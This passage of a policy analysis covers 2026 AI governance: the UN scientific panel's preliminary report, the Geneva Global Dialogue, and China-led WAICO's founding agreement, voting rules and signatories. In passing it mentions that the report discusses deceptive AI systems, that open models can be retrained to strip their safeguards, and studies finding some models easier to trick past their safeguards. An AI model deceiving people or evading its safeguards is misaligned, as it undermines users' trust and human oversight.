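Such rules would also help people judge the panel's work on subjects in which China has a stake. Its two Chinese members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, are evidently the same scientists who spoke at the meeting on 5 May. Both advise CAST, and Song has promoted WAICO to foreign officials. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and two of the 40 can't dictate a report. The United States also has two members, although it voted against the list, and African countries have eight, none of them from Zambia.

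### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. The report reviews existing research, and a comprehensive report is due in 2027. It discusses deceptive AI systems, cyberattacks and harm to children at length, but its findings on the AI divide support much of what Fu and Milambo said in New York.

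The panel argues that countries differ in their capacity to influence AI as well as their access to it. It breaks this capacity down into infrastructure, talent, and the government's ability to guide and regulate AI. A country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but still lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

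The report also suggests that China is only partly on the privileged side of the divide, because it depends on foreign suppliers for some of what poorer countries want from it. At several steps in making advanced AI chips, a single company has at least 80 percent of the world market. The panel names ASML of the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan for manufacturing and Nvidia of the United States for design.

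The panel agrees with Fu only in part about open models. It accepts that these models give countries more control, but points out that the developer can do almost nothing to stop misuse, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The panel wants this security gap addressed as open models become more dangerous. The general-purpose model underneath a diagnostic tool might cause this problem, though the tool itself is unlikely to.

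One of the report's examples resembles the health ministry's plans. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme saved the sight of thousands because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. A Zambian nurse's diagnostic tool, however accurate, will do little good for patients who need hospital care if the nearest hospital has no doctor to see them.

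Language is another obstacle for such tools, though it may be easier to overcome than it looks. The world has over 7,000 languages, and the panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 have enough data and digital infrastructure to be meaningfully included in AI.

The group most needs to know which kinds of capacity-building succeed in places like Zambia, but the panel has little evidence on this because, as it admits, most research on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking countries. The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it comes close to prescribing when it calls for "proactive investment" in neglected languages and cultures and says the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund for AI may help.

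### What the Geneva dialogue produced

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At least 30 UN members therefore sent no delegation, although all could take part. One of the four themed plenary sessions was on bridging the AI divide.

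The main outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: AI's promise for development, the persistent divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. On the divides, they called sustained investment, capacity-building and access to technology "essential", according to the UN Innovation Network.

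The co-chairs' abstract adds little to resolution 78/311, which had encouraged the same kinds of help two years earlier. It sets no amount and makes no one responsible for paying. A co-chairs' summary commits governments to less than a resolution does, because they do not have to negotiate or adopt it. The ministry could quote the abstract in an application for aid, but it would be better off quoting the resolution.

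The United States warned that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, was worried about dependence on any foreign supplier. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that poorer countries could come to rely on foreign AI trained on their own data. That could happen to the health ministry if it gave a company its recordings of patients and later had to pay for the resulting product.

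The most practical idea from Geneva was to make national AI rules compatible. According to Chatham House, Costa Rica suggested a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, tests in several languages and compatible accident reports. For example, if a medical chatbot in Kenya gave dangerous advice in Swahili, and Kenya and Zambia recorded such failures in the same format, a Zambian regulator could find the report before approving the chatbot. This would cost far less than a data centre, and neither the United States nor China would have to give up anything important.

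Chatham House sees this as part of a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would link existing initiatives and let smaller groups of countries work out common standards. The phrase may be too ambitious, since in the UN programme *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* it is the name of a 90-minute plenary session for exchanging views. Chatham House accepts that the approach can't bind the United States or China, or compete with WAICO or Pax Silica.

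The dialogue's future is also uncertain. Its second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Milambo helped to negotiate. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Assembly has not yet given the dialogue a mandate to meet after that. Guterres's successor cannot abolish the dialogue alone, because the Assembly created it, but could give it less attention and fewer staff.

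Even so, governments have few alternatives if they want every country to take part. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called it a rare opportunity while room for international cooperation is shrinking.

### The Global Network of centres

On 5 July, the day before the dialogue opened, the UN launched the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. China's deputy ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, attended and offered to help the network find more partners, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). Shen wanted the network to help countries in the Global South cooperate with one another.

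The network is meant to connect national centres that can help developing countries. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, published as *Secretary-General*, Guterres (2026) said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is a founding member.

The network was much easier to set up than the proposed Global Fund for AI, because governments could nominate centres that already existed and had their own budgets. It could still be useful. For example, a centre that tests speech software in African languages could show Zambia's health ministry how to test it in Bemba. But the centre would need money for the extra work, and Guterres did not mention a budget for the network when he spoke in Shanghai.

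### WAICO's founding agreement

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July, with Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Unlike the Group of Friends, WAICO will have a treaty, a budget and a permanent staff.

Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, described the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four aims: people-centred AI available to all, wider cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, a narrower AI divide, and joint work on AI's risks. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its tasks, which include capacity-building, scientific cooperation, open-source development and matching supply with demand among members.

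If the matching works as described, the health ministry could ask WAICO for a diagnostic tool in Bemba, and WAICO would look for a member that could supply one. Another of WAICO's tasks is to coordinate members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. This coordination goes well beyond what the Group of Friends does and is the main reason critics think WAICO could compete with the UN.

A Council of member states will take the decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend before the Council can decide anything. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. The table below assumes that nobody abstains.

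| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China, so the other members could in principle outvote it. He puts the smallest winning vote among 29 members at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is about 13.3, so the minimum would be 14.

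The first row of the table matters because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warned that a single member could then pass a decision. With two members present, that could happen only if the other abstained, since one vote out of two is not a two-thirds majority. But the broader worry is reasonable, because three countries could make WAICO's early decisions, such as its financial regulations, while the rest were still waiting for their parliaments to approve the agreement.

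WAICO members will pay yearly contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Union has a separate class for the least developed countries, so Zambia would probably pay very little. WAICO can also earn money from projects and take donations from governments, companies and individuals, provided the Council approves them and they do not distort WAICO's aims.

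The rule on donations will need careful enforcement. Huawei or Alibaba could donate to an organisation that helps governments find AI suppliers, and then offer to be the supplier. The Council would be wise to publish every donation and keep donors away from the matching service.

### Who has signed

The list below comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. SESEC counts Russia as part of Asia.

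| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
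| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven late signatories signed the next day, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population. The true share is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. India, the most populous country, has not joined, nor has any G7 member.

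Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said WAICO had few African participants and was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The first claim is wrong if they meant signatories, since ten of the first 29 were African, but their doubts about commitments are better founded.

The agreement binds a country only after that country ratifies it, although SESEC and Chinese officials call the signatories members. Zambia signed on the first day. Its constitution requires the National Assembly to approve a treaty before the government ratifies it, so members of parliament should have a chance to ask what WAICO will cost and whose technical standards it will promote.

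### Does WAICO support the UN or bypass it?

Fu answered this question at a briefing that China's mission held at UN headquarters on 31 July. According to China Daily's summary, Fu said WAICO would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work. Fu called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI and described WAICO as China's "concrete response to the aspirations of the Global South".

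Gill, who spoke at the same briefing, called the Shanghai conference "a significant step forward" for AI capacity-building and said that different initiatives should complement one another. But he also said that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". This differs only slightly from Fu's wording, though "inclusive" highlights the UN's main advantage over WAICO, its 193 members.

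Guterres had struck a similar balance in Shanghai two weeks earlier. He called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 AI governance initiative and praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success". But he also said that every nation needs a seat at the table and that the Global Dialogue had already built that table.

Neither man criticised WAICO, but this is weak evidence that the UN has no worries about it. Guterres was China's guest and was asking for its help with the network and the fund. If the UN's leaders thought WAICO was taking over their work, they would have good reasons to say so in private.

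Critics outside the UN disagree about whether WAICO poses a threat, and what kind. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 calls WAICO part of a strategy of building parallel institutions. Even without replacing the UN, Caster argues, WAICO could train officials, set standards and make China's approach to AI seem normal, and its members could then promote that approach in more influential bodies. Caster fears that the approach gives governments too much control over information and pays too little attention to human rights.

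Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank, sees WAICO, on the evidence so far, as a framework for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She doubts that its main purpose is to write rules. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through the use of Chinese models and equipment than through WAICO's documents. WAICO could also give China a standing group of supporters at the UN.

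The 5,000 training places support Blablová's description. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an introduction to a podcast from Tsinghua University, presents them and WAICO's launch as the conference's most notable results. But Xi promised the places to developing countries in general, so a country doesn't seem to need to join WAICO to get one. WAICO will have to offer more to be worth the membership fee.

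Magliveras makes the opposite complaint, that the UN has left a gap for WAICO to fill. The UN's dialogue and resolutions can't produce binding rules on AI, and there is no discussion of a UN treaty. He suggests that if WAICO wrote binding rules, the UN could hardly ignore them. This is possible but seems a long way off, because the tasks he lists are about coordination and consensus, and many of the signatories have little expertise in regulating AI. Even then, countries outside WAICO would not have to follow its rules.

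The 37 signatories have 19 percent of the votes in the General Assembly, so even if they all voted together, they could not pass a resolution without persuading many other governments. So far, WAICO is better understood as a smaller organisation beside the UN than as a replacement for it. It would start to bypass the UN if its members agreed on technical standards among themselves and then declined to discuss changes to them in bodies open to everyone, such as the International Telecommunication Union. Sharing its tests and training materials with countries that have not joined would support the UN.

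WAICO could help improve AI safety. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. Governments that plan to use these models in hospitals and schools have a strong interest in better testing, and they might get more cooperation from Chinese developers through WAICO than on their own.

### The group after May

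WAICO creates a problem for the Group of Friends as well as for the UN. Both WAICO and the group are supposed to promote capacity-building, but only WAICO will have its own staff and income. China also needs the group less as a platform. China's own briefing on 31 July drew representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations, compared with over 50 at the group's meeting in May.

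The group can still reach governments that are unlikely to join a Chinese-led organisation. Britain and France attended its first meeting in 2024, but neither has signed the WAICO agreement. The group also gives Zambia a more prominent position than it has in WAICO, where it is one of ten African countries that signed on the first day.

The Hangzhou workshop in late May was the last event that Fu had described in advance as the group's. China's mission organised the July briefing, the Foreign Ministry counted the September workshop in Beijing as part of its own series, and the progress report published in October was about China's Action Plan. It is unclear whether the group met during the General Assembly session that opened in September. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised doubted that the session would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China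 cooperated on specific problems.
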